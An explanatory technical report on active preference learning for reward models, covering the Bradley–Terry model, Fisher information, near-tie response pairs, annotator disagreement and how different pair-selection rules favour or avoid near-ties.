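# Near-tie response pairs and unreliable human labels in active preference learning

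## Learning rewards from comparisons and choosing what to label

Active preference learning is a group of methods for choosing which comparisons people should make when their choices train a machine-learning system. A person sees two outputs, such as two chatbot answers or two movements of a robot arm, and picks the better one. A program then uses many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a function that gives every output a number, its reward, so that the outputs people prefer get higher numbers. Developers train the chatbot or robot to produce outputs with high reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this report, a "response" is either kind of output, and a "label" is one person's choice between two responses.

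*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset of human judgements of chatbot answers. A user asked whether the system knew who the South African president was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, since office-holders change. The user preferred the second answer. The label records only which answer won, so a narrow win and an obvious one look the same in the data.

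### Why people compare, and what it costs

Some systems ask people to score each response directly, but comparison became the usual method because scores are hard to give consistently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that a second response gives people a reference point they lack when judging one response alone. Comparing also takes less skill than demonstrating. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from the choices of people who could recognise a good backflip on video but could not steer the robot through one.

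In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared clips lasting one or two seconds and answered in three to five seconds on average. The experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Text takes longer to read and check. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports between ten seconds and five minutes for each pair of language-model responses, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Its team of fewer than 20 annotators produced some 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher figure of $1.30 a pair, which covers only labour and is based on the crowdworker bill for a 2022 data collection.

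Generating another response costs almost nothing compared with human labelling, and an AI system can do the labelling too. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a fully synthetic pair, with the conversation written by one language model and the label supplied by another, at one to two cents. At every budget up to $1,000, models trained on synthetic pairs did as well as or better than models trained on human-labelled ones. Human labels did better only at $13,000, on the helpfulness task, for two of the three models tested. An AI judge scored the results, which may favour training data labelled by another AI. If this result holds, it becomes more important to choose carefully which pairs people label, because a project that relies mostly on AI labels will buy few human ones. In the Skywork project, people verified fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million pairs in the final training set, and the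 team credits those pairs with most of the gain in performance.

Labels are scarce and responses are plentiful, which suggests generating more responses and choosing carefully which to label. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, describe the common practice as generating a few responses to each prompt and labelling one pair or all of them. They propose generating many more responses and labelling only the most useful pairs. In one of their experiments, each prompt got eight responses, and they picked one of the 28 possible pairs for labelling. Picking well requires a way to measure how useful a label will be before anyone has given it.

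### The linear Bradley–Terry model

The standard measure starts from a simple model of the person's choice, which represents each response as a list of numbers called its *features*. For a language model, these are usually the activations in the network's last hidden layer, of which LLaMA 7B has 4,096. The reward of a response is a weighted sum of its features. The weights, written θ, are the *reward parameters* that the labels are used to estimate.

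For a pair of responses, let z be the features of the first minus the features of the second. The difference in reward between them is then

m = z·θ,

and this number is the *margin* of the pair. A pair whose margin is close to zero is a *near-tie*, whether or not the two responses look alike. The Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 statistics paper, turns the margin into a probability. The person picks the first response with probability

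σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

At a margin of 0, each response is equally likely to win. At a margin of 1, the better response wins about 73% of the time, and at a margin of 4, about 98%. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Only differences in reward matter under this model, since adding a constant to every reward leaves every margin unchanged. Fitting θ becomes an ordinary logistic regression, with z as the input and the person's choice as the outcome. The model also assumes the same noise scale for every pair and annotator, so how much labels vary depends only on the margin. This may not hold for real people, and Christiano and colleagues already adjusted for this by assuming that 10% of answers were random.

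### What one label is worth

Suppose an annotator labels one pair, and write y = 1 if the first response wins and y = 0 if the second does. The log-likelihood of that label, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made, is

ℓ = y log σ(m) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(m)).

The slope of σ at m equals σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). Using this, the derivative of ℓ with respect to the margin simplifies to y − σ(m), the gap between the actual choice and the expected one. Because m = z·θ, the derivative with respect to the parameters is (y − σ(m)) z. *Fisher information*, the usual statistical measure of how far one observation should narrow an estimate, is the average of this vector times its own transpose, taken over the answers that the person might give. The average of (y − σ(m))² is the variance of a coin that lands heads with probability σ(m), which is σ(m)(1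 − σ(m)). One label therefore contributes

I = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) z zᵀ.

The formula has two parts. The matrix z zᵀ has a row and a column for each feature, and it captures which combinations of features separate the two responses and how strongly. The number in front is a weight that depends only on the margin, and it falls quickly as the outcome becomes predictable:

| Margin m | Chance that the better response wins | Weight σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) | Labels needed to equal the weight of one label at margin 0 |
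|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 14.2 |

A label that was easy to predict adds little to the reward estimate. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares this to a world chess champion beating a beginner, a result from which we learn little about either player's strength.

The most random labels get the most weight because the choice probability is most sensitive to the margin m near a tie. For any yes-or-no answer whose probability depends on m, the information about m is the square of the slope of that probability divided by the variance of the answer. Near a tie the variance is highest, which lowers the information, but the slope is also highest, and it is squared. Raising the margin from 0 to 0.5 moves the choice probability from 50% to 62%, a shift that a modest number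 of labels can detect. Raising it from 4 to 4.5 moves the probability from 98.2% to 98.9%, which takes far more labels to detect. Under the Bradley–Terry model the slope equals the variance, so the information simplifies to σ(m)(1 − σ(m)).

A label's value depends on z as well as the weight. If the two responses have identical features, z is zero and the label carries no information, even though the weight is at its maximum of 0.250. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) makes this limiting case explicit. Han and colleagues point out a practical version, in which every response to a prompt is a near-duplicate of the others and some directions in θ stay unknown however many comparisons people make.

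### Choosing the pairs

The information matrices of separate labels add up. With many labels, the inverse of their sum approximates the covariance of the estimate of θ, which describes how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the process with new labels. *Optimal design*, a branch of statistics, therefore uses the labeling budget on a set of pairs whose summed information matrix is large.

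The size of a matrix can be measured in several ways, most commonly here by its determinant. A design that maximises the determinant is called D-optimal, and it shrinks the volume of the region in which θ plausibly lies. For example, suppose there are two features, θ = (1, 1), and two available pairs with z = (2, 0) and z = (0, 2). Both pairs have a margin of 2 and a weight of 0.105. Two labels on the first pair give a matrix with 0.84 in one corner and zeros elsewhere, whose determinant is zero because the second parameter remains unknown. One label on each pair gives 0.42 in both diagonal corners and a determinant of about 0.18. The best second pair to label therefore depends on the first, which a score that rates each pair in isolation does not take into account.

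The method is circular because the weight depends on the margin, the margin depends on θ, and the labels are collected to estimate θ. Statisticians call such a design "locally" optimal, since it is best only for one assumed value of the parameters. In practice people plug in a guess. Shen and colleagues use the choice probabilities predicted by the current reward model. Han and colleagues, whose design targets the quality of the final language model rather than θ alone, use the parameters of the model before any preference training. They prove that the resulting design stays within a constant factor of the best one, where the constant depends on how far the guess is from the true parameters. In their simulations, it performed almost as well as a design built on the true parameters. The simulated labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the simulations could not show how the design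 performs when people's choices deviate from that model.

Plain optimal design fixes the whole batch before labelling starts, which suits companies that send work to annotators in bulk. *Active selection* uses the labels as they come in. It starts with a few labelled pairs, a large pool of unlabelled ones and a first reward model. A *selection rule* scores the pairs in the pool, annotators label the highest-scoring ones, and the program retrains the reward model on the enlarged set. This repeats until the budget is spent. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better. It picks each question to maximise the mutual information between the answer and the reward weights, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights from hearing the answer.

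Many selection rules need no information matrix. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the labels and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They called this "a crude approximation" and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Some selection rules favor near-ties, and others avoid them.

### The worry about near-ties

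Kaufmann and colleagues note in passing that questions chosen only for how informative they are may be hard for people to answer. For pairs of responses, the argument behind this concern has three premises.

1. Selection rules that look for informative pairs send near-ties to annotators much more often than random choice would.
2. Labels on near-ties are worse than the Bradley–Terry model predicts.
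3. The shortfall makes near-tie labels poor purchases, in that the same money spent on pairs with larger margins would improve the reward model more.

If all three premises hold, active selection uses much of its labeling budget on the wrong pairs, and a team might do better to label pairs at random. Each premise can fail independently, and the sections below test each one separately.

The table of weights seems to establish the first premise, but it leaves out z zᵀ. This term is larger for pairs whose responses differ more, and such pairs often have large margins too.

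The second premise requires labels on close pairs to be less reliable than the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If the true margin between two responses is zero, the model predicts that people will split evenly, and the weight of 0.250 already accounts for that disagreement. Showing that people disagree on close pairs therefore doesn't support the premise. Supporting it would take evidence that labels are more random than the margin implies, or that something other than the reward, such as response length, biases them toward one side.

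Someone who accepts the other two premises can still reject the third. Extra noise could halve the weight of a near-tie label, from 0.250 to 0.125, and the label would still carry more weight than a clean label at a margin of 2, for feature differences of the same size.

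## Near-ties, similar pairs and what makes a label unreliable

All three premises concern near-ties, and the second also depends on what counts as an unreliable label. There is no standard cutoff for how close to zero the true margin m of a near-tie must be. With a cutoff of 0.5 in either direction, the better response in a near-tie wins at most 62% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. Nobody observes the true margin, and a small margin is not the same as two responses looking alike, the current reward model scoring them about equally, or annotators disagreeing about them.

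### Similar responses, equal scores and split votes

A *similar pair* is one whose two responses have nearly the same features, so z is close to zero. An example is two drafts of an email that differ by one harmless word. In the linear model, a small z means a small margin, because the size of m = z·θ is at most the length of z times the length of θ. Similar pairs are therefore near-ties, but many near-ties are not similar. For example, two essays on the same question, one a memoir and the other a statistical argument, can be equally good for different reasons. Their features differ a great deal, but the margin is zero because their advantages cancel.

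This difference greatly affects how informative a label is. Let θ = (1, 1). Suppose the two drafts have z = (0.1, 0), which gives a margin of 0.1, and the two essays have z = (3, −3), which gives a margin of 0. The weights σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) are almost equal, at 0.249 for the drafts and 0.250 for the essays. But after multiplying by z zᵀ, a label on the drafts contributes 0.0025 to the information about the first parameter, and a label on the essays contributes 2.25, about 900 times as much.

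Similarity here means similar features, not similar wording. Two answers to a medical question may differ only by the word "not", yet one may be dangerous. If the features capture the change in meaning, z is large and the margin can be large too. If they don't, no choice of θ can give the two answers different rewards.

The reward model's scores give an *estimated margin*, which is z multiplied by the current estimate of θ. Suppose the true θ is (1, 1) but the estimate is (1, 0), because no labelled pair so far differed in the second feature. A pair with z = (0, 3) then has an estimated margin of 0 but a true margin of 3, and annotators would pick the better response 95% of the time. Before training, when every weight is zero, all pairs have an estimated margin of zero. The estimated margin can also have the wrong sign. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*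 (2025) gives an example in which a reward model scored a wrong answer above the correct one.

Annotators can also split evenly on a pair that no single annotator finds close. For example, suppose half of readers love a blunt answer and the other half reject it in favor of a bland one, so that the blunt answer's margin is +4 for the first half and −4 for the second. Each reader's choice is 98% predictable, yet the blunt answer wins half the votes, as it would if the two answers were equally good.

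In a divided group, the "true margin" also depends on how one combines people's margins. If 70% of readers have a margin of +1 and 30% have a margin of −4, the average margin is −0.5, which favours the second response, but readers choose the first response 52% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to such mixed choices ranks responses by a rule like a Borda count, which rewards winning many comparisons, rather than by average reward. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, credit this result to a 2024 paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

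| Pair | True margin | Feature difference z | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two very different essays of equal merit | Zero | Large | Split evenly |
| Two drafts one harmless word apart | Near zero | Near zero | Split almost evenly |
| Two answers that differ in a feature the reward model has not learned | Large, though the estimate is zero | Large | Mostly agree |
| A blunt answer half of readers love, against a bland one | Zero on average, large for each reader | Large | Split evenly |

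### Expected noise, excess noise and systematic bias

*Expected noise* is the variation in labels that the Bradley–Terry model predicts at a given margin, so an even split on the two essays is no evidence against the model. Low agreement across a whole dataset is only weak evidence against it. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between annotators on a public dataset from Anthropic, but two people who both follow the model would agree that often on pairs with a margin of about 1.1.

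*Excess noise* is random label error beyond that prediction. If tired annotators pick the better response only 62% of the time at a margin of 1, instead of the predicted 73%, their labels have excess noise. A lower scale, β = 0.5 in σ(βm), gives this 62%. So does a *flip rate* ε of about 0.235, where ε is the probability that a label is recorded the wrong way round.

When the margin is exactly zero, excess noise doesn't change the expected split of votes. σ(β·0) is one half for any β, and flipping some of the labels in an even split leaves it even, so a careful annotator and one who clicks at random both choose each response half the time. Their choices differ only when the margin is not zero, and the careful annotator's shift faster as it grows. A test of the second premise therefore has to compare error rates across a range of margins.

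Such a test also needs a measure of reward that does not come from the same votes, because a margin of 2 with β = 0.5 produces the same vote probabilities as a margin of 1 with β = 1. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) had this problem with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several people rate each pair for direction and strength. Its audit withheld one annotator's judgement and kept the pairs on which all the others agreed about the direction. The withheld annotator was more likely to agree when the others' judgements were stronger. According to the paper, this could mean that the reward gap is larger, or that the gap is the same size and the noise is smaller.

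*Systematic bias* is a consistent influence on labels from something other than the reward. Suppose annotators favour longer responses by an amount worth one unit of reward. In a tied pair, the longer response then wins 73% of the time. Collecting more labels makes the 73% estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias, so the reward model learns to reward length. The bias also makes annotators agree more often on the tied pair than they should, so high agreement doesn't prove that labels are good. Whether an influence counts as bias depends on what the reward is meant to measure. If longer answers serve readers better, length belongs in the reward.

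### "Mislabelled" pairs in simulations

Research on reward models sometimes treats expected noise as error. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) compared training methods in more than 12,000 runs with simulated annotators, using an existing reward model's scores as the "true" scores. To make the annotators more realistic than ones who err at random, they assumed that responses with similar scores are more likely to be "mislabeled". The simulated annotator picks the higher-scoring response with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the size of the difference between the two scores and β is 1 by default.

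With β = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model. Sun and colleagues calculate that if the rewards of responses to a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, annotators label 67.5% of random pairs correctly. In the other 32.5%, they choose the lower-reward response, and these labels are all expected noise.

Sun and colleagues also varied β from 0.5 to 10, which changed the share of wrong labels from 38% to 5%. But they used the same β for all pairs in a run, which only changes the units of reward, so the Bradley–Terry model fits the labels exactly once every reward is multiplied by β. The simulation is reasonable for its purpose, which was to compare training methods under noisy labels. But it assumes that labels on near-ties are no worse than the model predicts, so it can't show that they are.

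In the "Similar Comparison" setting of the same experiments, the program scored ten responses to each prompt and paired the two in the middle of the ranking. These responses have similar scores, which makes them a near-tie, but their features may be far apart.

Sun and colleagues also explain where expected noise could come from. In their derivation, each annotator's choice is fixed. A person adds a personal bias to the reward of each response and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between a person's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across people, the share of people choosing the first response is σ(m). They note that randomness within each person's judgement leads to the same formula. When each person labels a pair only once, the two explanations predict the same data.

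If people's choices are fixed, the strength of their preferences can distinguish the two equally good essays from the blunt answer. Under the logistic assumption, personal margins on a tied pair cluster around zero, and only about 4% of people have a margin beyond 4 in either direction, whereas everyone does with the blunt answer. A dataset that records preference strength can therefore show whether a split vote comes from weak preferences or from strong, opposing ones.

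### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets that allow this. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four annotators judged each pair, choosing a response or a tie and saying whether a chosen response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. They also restored the high-disagreement pairs that the public version of HelpSteer2 had excluded.

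They call a pair *diverging* if annotators disagreed on which response was better, excluding pairs on which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. The excluded pairs are the ones that look most like near-ties.

The percentages alone don't show that people hold opposing views. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even at a margin of 2, where there is a clear winner, four annotators disagree about 40% of the time and three annotators about 31%. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, similarly notes that a 2–1 split in its data may reflect a real difference in judgement or one person misreading the post.

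Strength of preference is better evidence. In 74 of 500 MultiPref test pairs and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 test pairs, at least one annotator on each side thought their choice was significantly better. Weak preferences around a tie would rarely produce this.

To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

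| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Model's ability to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
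| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and broken output | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. Both are reasonable, and which is better depends on how much the reader wants to read. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not annotator error. They base this on their own classification of the pairs, on which they agreed only moderately (Cohen's κ was 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, they attributed disagreement to error in only a minority of pairs in each dataset.

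Length appears here as a source of disagreement, but it is also a well-known source of systematic bias. It can be both, because annotators as a group may lean towards longer answers while some consistently prefer short ones.

Other researchers draw the line between error and taste differently. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves "noise" for unwanted variation, such as lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, and treats disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences as signal. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out labels that logically contradict each other and models the remaining variation, where annotators agree on the winner and differ only on how much better it is. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds the possibility that a person has no preference and answers only because the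 task requires it. Such a label is random however much the two responses differ in quality, so it counts as excess noise rather than taste.

Labels also depend on who gives them. Each pair in MultiPref has two labels from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that the two groups disagree substantially on individual pairs, yet rank the six language models that wrote the responses in the same order. Averaging over thousands of pairs can hide disagreements that still affect a reward model, because the model learns from the individual pairs.

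### Reward models on diverging pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley–Terry reward models, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and measured how strongly each one favoured its preferred response. They trained one version on the majority label for each pair and another on every annotator's label. The numbers are the average probability that the model gave to the response it preferred:

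| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators reported a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

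The models favoured one response about as strongly on diverging pairs as on pairs where people agreed, so the estimated margin can't be used to distinguish them. A preference probability of 0.80 corresponds to an estimated margin of about 1.4, well outside any sensible cutoff for a near-tie. Some confidence is justified on diverging pairs, since a 3–1 vote counts as diverging and has a winning share of 0.75. Only the pairs that most annotators called ties had clearly smaller estimated margins.

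The researchers tested this by using a small estimated margin to detect diverging pairs. They measured AUROC, which here is the probability that a random diverging pair has a smaller estimated margin than a random pair on which people agreed, so guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref.

A selection rule that picks the smallest estimated margins would therefore find diverging pairs about as often as random selection, or less often, and may miss the pairs on which people disagree most. So we can infer little about the labels such a rule would collect from evidence that people disagree on a quarter or more of pairs. The test is limited because these models had finished training on full datasets, while active selection often starts with a much weaker model whose estimated margins may be wrong in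 other ways.

Finding diverging pairs takes a different kind of reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained one that predicts a mean and a variance for each response, and flags a pair as diverging when the spread is large compared with the gap between the means. It raised the AUROC for finding these pairs to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting which response people prefer. It still misses many diverging pairs.

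Part of the problem may be that such models assume a bell curve. When readers either love or reject the blunt answer, a bell curve puts the most probability between the two groups, where there are no readers. Wang and colleagues instead train a model that can produce a distribution of any shape. Its predicted distributions had more separate peaks for responses on which repeated human annotations disagreed more.

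Bell-curve models have a problem similar to the one with β. The probability that one response wins depends on the gap between the means divided by the combined spread, so doubling every mean and every spread predicts the same choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that preference data alone can't determine the means and spreads. Its training uses four datasets with several annotators per pair, and the target is the share of votes for each response. Before Zhang and colleagues released the individual annotations, public preference datasets had only one label per pair or a single combined one, and a model can't use a single label to tell a near-tie from a pair that divides readers.

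## Which selection rules seek near-ties

A selection rule scores a pair before anyone has labelled it, so it can use only the current reward model's estimated margin m̂ and the uncertainty of that estimate, expressed as a standard deviation s. In the linear model, s² = zᵀH⁻¹z, where H is the sum of the information matrices of all the labels so far. Teams that train several reward models can instead use the spread of the models' estimated margins.

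Two pairs can both have m̂ = 0 but differ in s. One might have s = 0.1 because many labels have shown that it is close to a tie, and the other s = 2 because the labels so far provide little information about it. Selection rules differ mainly in how they combine m̂ and s, which determines how many near-ties they send to annotators.

### Designs that leave out the margin

The simplest optimal designs use only the feature differences z between paired responses. D-optimal design chooses pairs that maximise the determinant of Σ z zᵀ. G-optimal design minimises the largest value of zᵀ(Σ z zᵀ)⁻¹z over the pool, which limits the uncertainty of any estimated margin. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, note that many recent methods adopt one of these two criteria.

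Leaving out the margin amounts to assuming that every pair is a tie. In *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019), the information matrix of the Bradley–Terry model reduces to that of an ordinary linear model if both responses have an equal chance of winning every comparison. A design that gives all pairs the same weight doesn't pick out the actual ties. With θ = (1, 1), the pairs z = (3, −3) and z = (3, 3) have the same length, so they count equally before any labels come in. The first has a margin of 0. The second has a margin of 6, so the better response wins 99.8% of the time and the label gives almost no information. Doubling z doubles the margin, so long feature differences tend to have large margins, and these designs may send annotators fewer near-ties than random choice would.

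The same holds for picking the pair with the largest s, which Liu and colleagues list among the common scores as posterior variance.

### Designs that weight each pair by its margin

The full Fisher information multiplies z zᵀ by the weight σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), written w(m) from here on. Adding one label to a set then multiplies the determinant of H by

1 + w(m̂) s²,

so a D-optimal rule that adds pairs one at a time picks the pair with the highest w(m̂)s². Before any labels, with H set to the identity matrix, z = (3, −3) and z = (3, 3) both have s² = 18. The tie scores 4.5 and the other pair 0.04.

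The weight favours near-ties, but a pair with a margin of 2 still scores higher than a tie if its s² is more than 2.4 times as large. Pairs of similar responses score close to zero because a small z makes s small. Weighted designs therefore select near-ties whose responses differ a great deal.

### When a wider margin gives more information

Near-ties are not always the most informative pairs, even if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose that the answers to a homework question differ only in how many mistakes they contain. All feature differences then point the same way, and only the length of z varies. A pair with a small margin must also have a small z, so every near-tie is a similar pair. Because the length of z is proportional to m, the information from one label is proportional to

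m² w(m).

The first factor grows with the margin and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative of the product's logarithm to zero gives 2/m = 2σ(m) − 1. Since 2σ(m) − 1 = tanh(m/2), the product peaks where m·tanh(m/2) = 2, at m ≈ 2.40. At that margin, the better response wins about 92% of the time.

| Margin m | Chance that the better response wins | m² w(m) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
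| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 13% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 45% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.420 | 96% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.407 | 93% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.283 | 64% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.089 | 20% |

A team would need seven or eight labels at a margin of 0.5 to learn as much as from one label at 2.4. The curve is fairly flat around its peak, so a label at any margin between 2 and 3 is almost as informative.

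With many features, a pair can have a large z and still be a tie, and the weighted design can exploit this. But m² w(m) still matters because it also measures how much a label reveals about the overall scale of the rewards. Doubling θ doubles every nonzero margin but leaves a margin of zero unchanged, so labels on exact ties fit θ and 2θ equally well. These labels show how people trade off different merits, but not how strongly people care about them.

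The scale of the rewards affects the training that follows, but not which of two responses the reward model ranks first. Liu and colleagues describe the usual objective as expected reward minus a constant τ times a penalty for moving away from the starting language model. Doubling all rewards therefore has the same effect as halving τ.

### The smallest estimated margin

The rule that most directly seeks near-ties picks the pair with the smallest |m̂|. With a single reward model, this is also the pair whose predicted choice probability is closest to one half and whose predicted label has the highest entropy (unpredictability, which peaks at 1 bit for a fair coin). *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which tests active selection for language models, names margin and entropy rules as the classic forms of uncertainty sampling.

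The score leaves out s, so it treats a pair that many labels have shown to be a tie the same as one about which nothing is known. It also leaves out the length of z, so two identical responses, which have m̂ = 0, are selected first even though a label on them carries no information. If the pool had many near-duplicates, this rule would waste much of the labeling budget.

Researchers have applied the idea to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The language model implies a reward for each response, based on how much training has raised that response's probability. *CoAct* (2026) uses a baseline called "preference certainty", which selects the pairs with the smallest difference in implied reward, and credits it to *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024). However, the 2024 paper uses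 that name for the opposite rule, which selects the pairs with the *largest* difference.

The 2024 rule relies on the size of the training update. Each label changes the model in proportion to the probability the model had given to the other outcome. At m̂ = 4, this factor is 0.98 if the annotator contradicts the model and 0.02 if the annotator agrees. For an estimated tie it is 0.5 either way. The paper argues that pairs with large estimated margins lead to large corrections early in training, because the model is often confidently wrong then. But the average factor at m̂ = 4 matches that of a tie only if annotators contradict the model half the time. The update also has a second factor, which depends on how differently the two responses affect the model's parameters, and this could favour pairs with large estimated margins.

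### Disagreement among reward models

According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the most common uncertainty-based rule is to pick the pairs on which several reward models disagree most, as Christiano and colleagues did. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) argue in *S-EPOA*, which presents a method for training simulated robots, that this rule selects pairs people can't tell apart. Their Proposition 1 is the most explicit argument for this claim.

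The proposition concerns two clips of robot behaviour whose true returns (total rewards) differ by Δ. Each reward model estimates the return of each clip, and the estimates follow a normal distribution centred on the true return, with the same standard deviation c for every clip. The proof has three steps:

1. If the two estimates are independent, their difference is normal with mean Δ and standard deviation √2·c.
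2. Each model turns its difference into a choice probability with σ. The variance of this probability across models has no exact formula, so the proof replaces σ with a rescaled normal curve. This gives a variance of about μ(1 − μ)(1 − 1/t), where μ = σ(Δ/t) is the average probability and t = √(1 + πc²/4).
3. Since t doesn't depend on Δ, only μ(1 − μ) changes with the difference in returns. It is highest at Δ = 0 and falls as Δ grows, so disagreement is highest on ties.

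With c = 1, the formula gives a variance of 0.063 at Δ = 0, 0.038 at Δ = 2 and 0.011 at Δ = 4. Numerical integration gives 0.068 at Δ = 0 and 0.033 at Δ = 2, so the approximation is reasonable but slightly understates how strongly the rule favors ties.

The assumption of equal, independent errors is more doubtful. If two clips are almost identical, a reward model that overrates one will overrate the other by nearly the same amount, so the errors cancel in the difference. All the models then predict a margin near zero and hardly disagree, whereas under the proposition their disagreement would be at its maximum. Mu and colleagues conclude that the rule picks clips with similar behaviour, but their proof is about similar returns, and very different behaviours can have the same return. They do show one pair picked by disagreement in which the two clips look alike, so the rule can pick similar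 clips when the reward models are neural networks.

If the uncertainty can differ between pairs, the variance of the predicted probability is about w(m̂)² s² when s is small. Because the weight is squared, disagreement favours near-ties more strongly than the D-optimal score does. A pair with a margin of 2 needs an s² about 5.7 times that of a tie to score higher, compared with 2.4 times under the D-optimal score. A pair with m̂ = 2 can still score higher if it is uncertain enough. With s = 1.41, its predicted probability has a variance of 0.033, compared with 0.014 for a tie with s = 0.5.

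Some versions count votes instead. In *Subspace Inference*, each model predicts a winner, and the rule picks the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. A vote records only the sign of a model's margin. If the models' margins centre on zero, the votes split evenly whether the margins range over ±0.1 or ±4, so this version scores a known tie the same as an unexplored pair.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a related rule, InfoMax, for picking two of several responses to a prompt. It takes the pair with the widest confidence interval on the choice probability, regardless of the responses' predicted quality. Because the width is measured on the probability scale, the rule again favors near-ties. A margin known to within ±1 gives a choice probability between 27% and 73% if m̂ = 0, but between 95% and 99% if m̂ = 4. Another rule in the same paper, double Thompson sampling, draws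 a random reward for each response between its lower and upper bounds and picks the response with the highest draw, then redraws until a different response wins. This often pairs two strong responses, which are likely to be close in reward even though the rule doesn't use the margin.

To counter the effect they describe, Mu and colleagues multiply disagreement by a term that grows with the difference in estimated return between the two behaviours. Their score is

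(1 + return difference) × (1 + disagreement),

with both terms scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with maximum disagreement and no difference in return scores 2, as does a pair with the maximum difference and no disagreement. A pair halfway along both scales scores 2.25. The rule therefore moves selection toward larger margins without excluding near-ties.

### Expected information gain

Expected information gain, also called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), separates what the reward model doesn't know from what no label could settle. It starts with a probability distribution over θ and asks how much one label should reduce the entropy of that distribution. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) sets out the derivation. Averaging the reduction over the possible labels and applying Bayes' rule turns the entropy of θ, which is hard to compute, into two entropies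 of the label:

gain = H(average of σ(m)) − average of H(σ(m)),

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome and both averages run over the plausible values of θ. The first term is how unpredictable the label is now. The second is how unpredictable it would remain if someone revealed the true θ.

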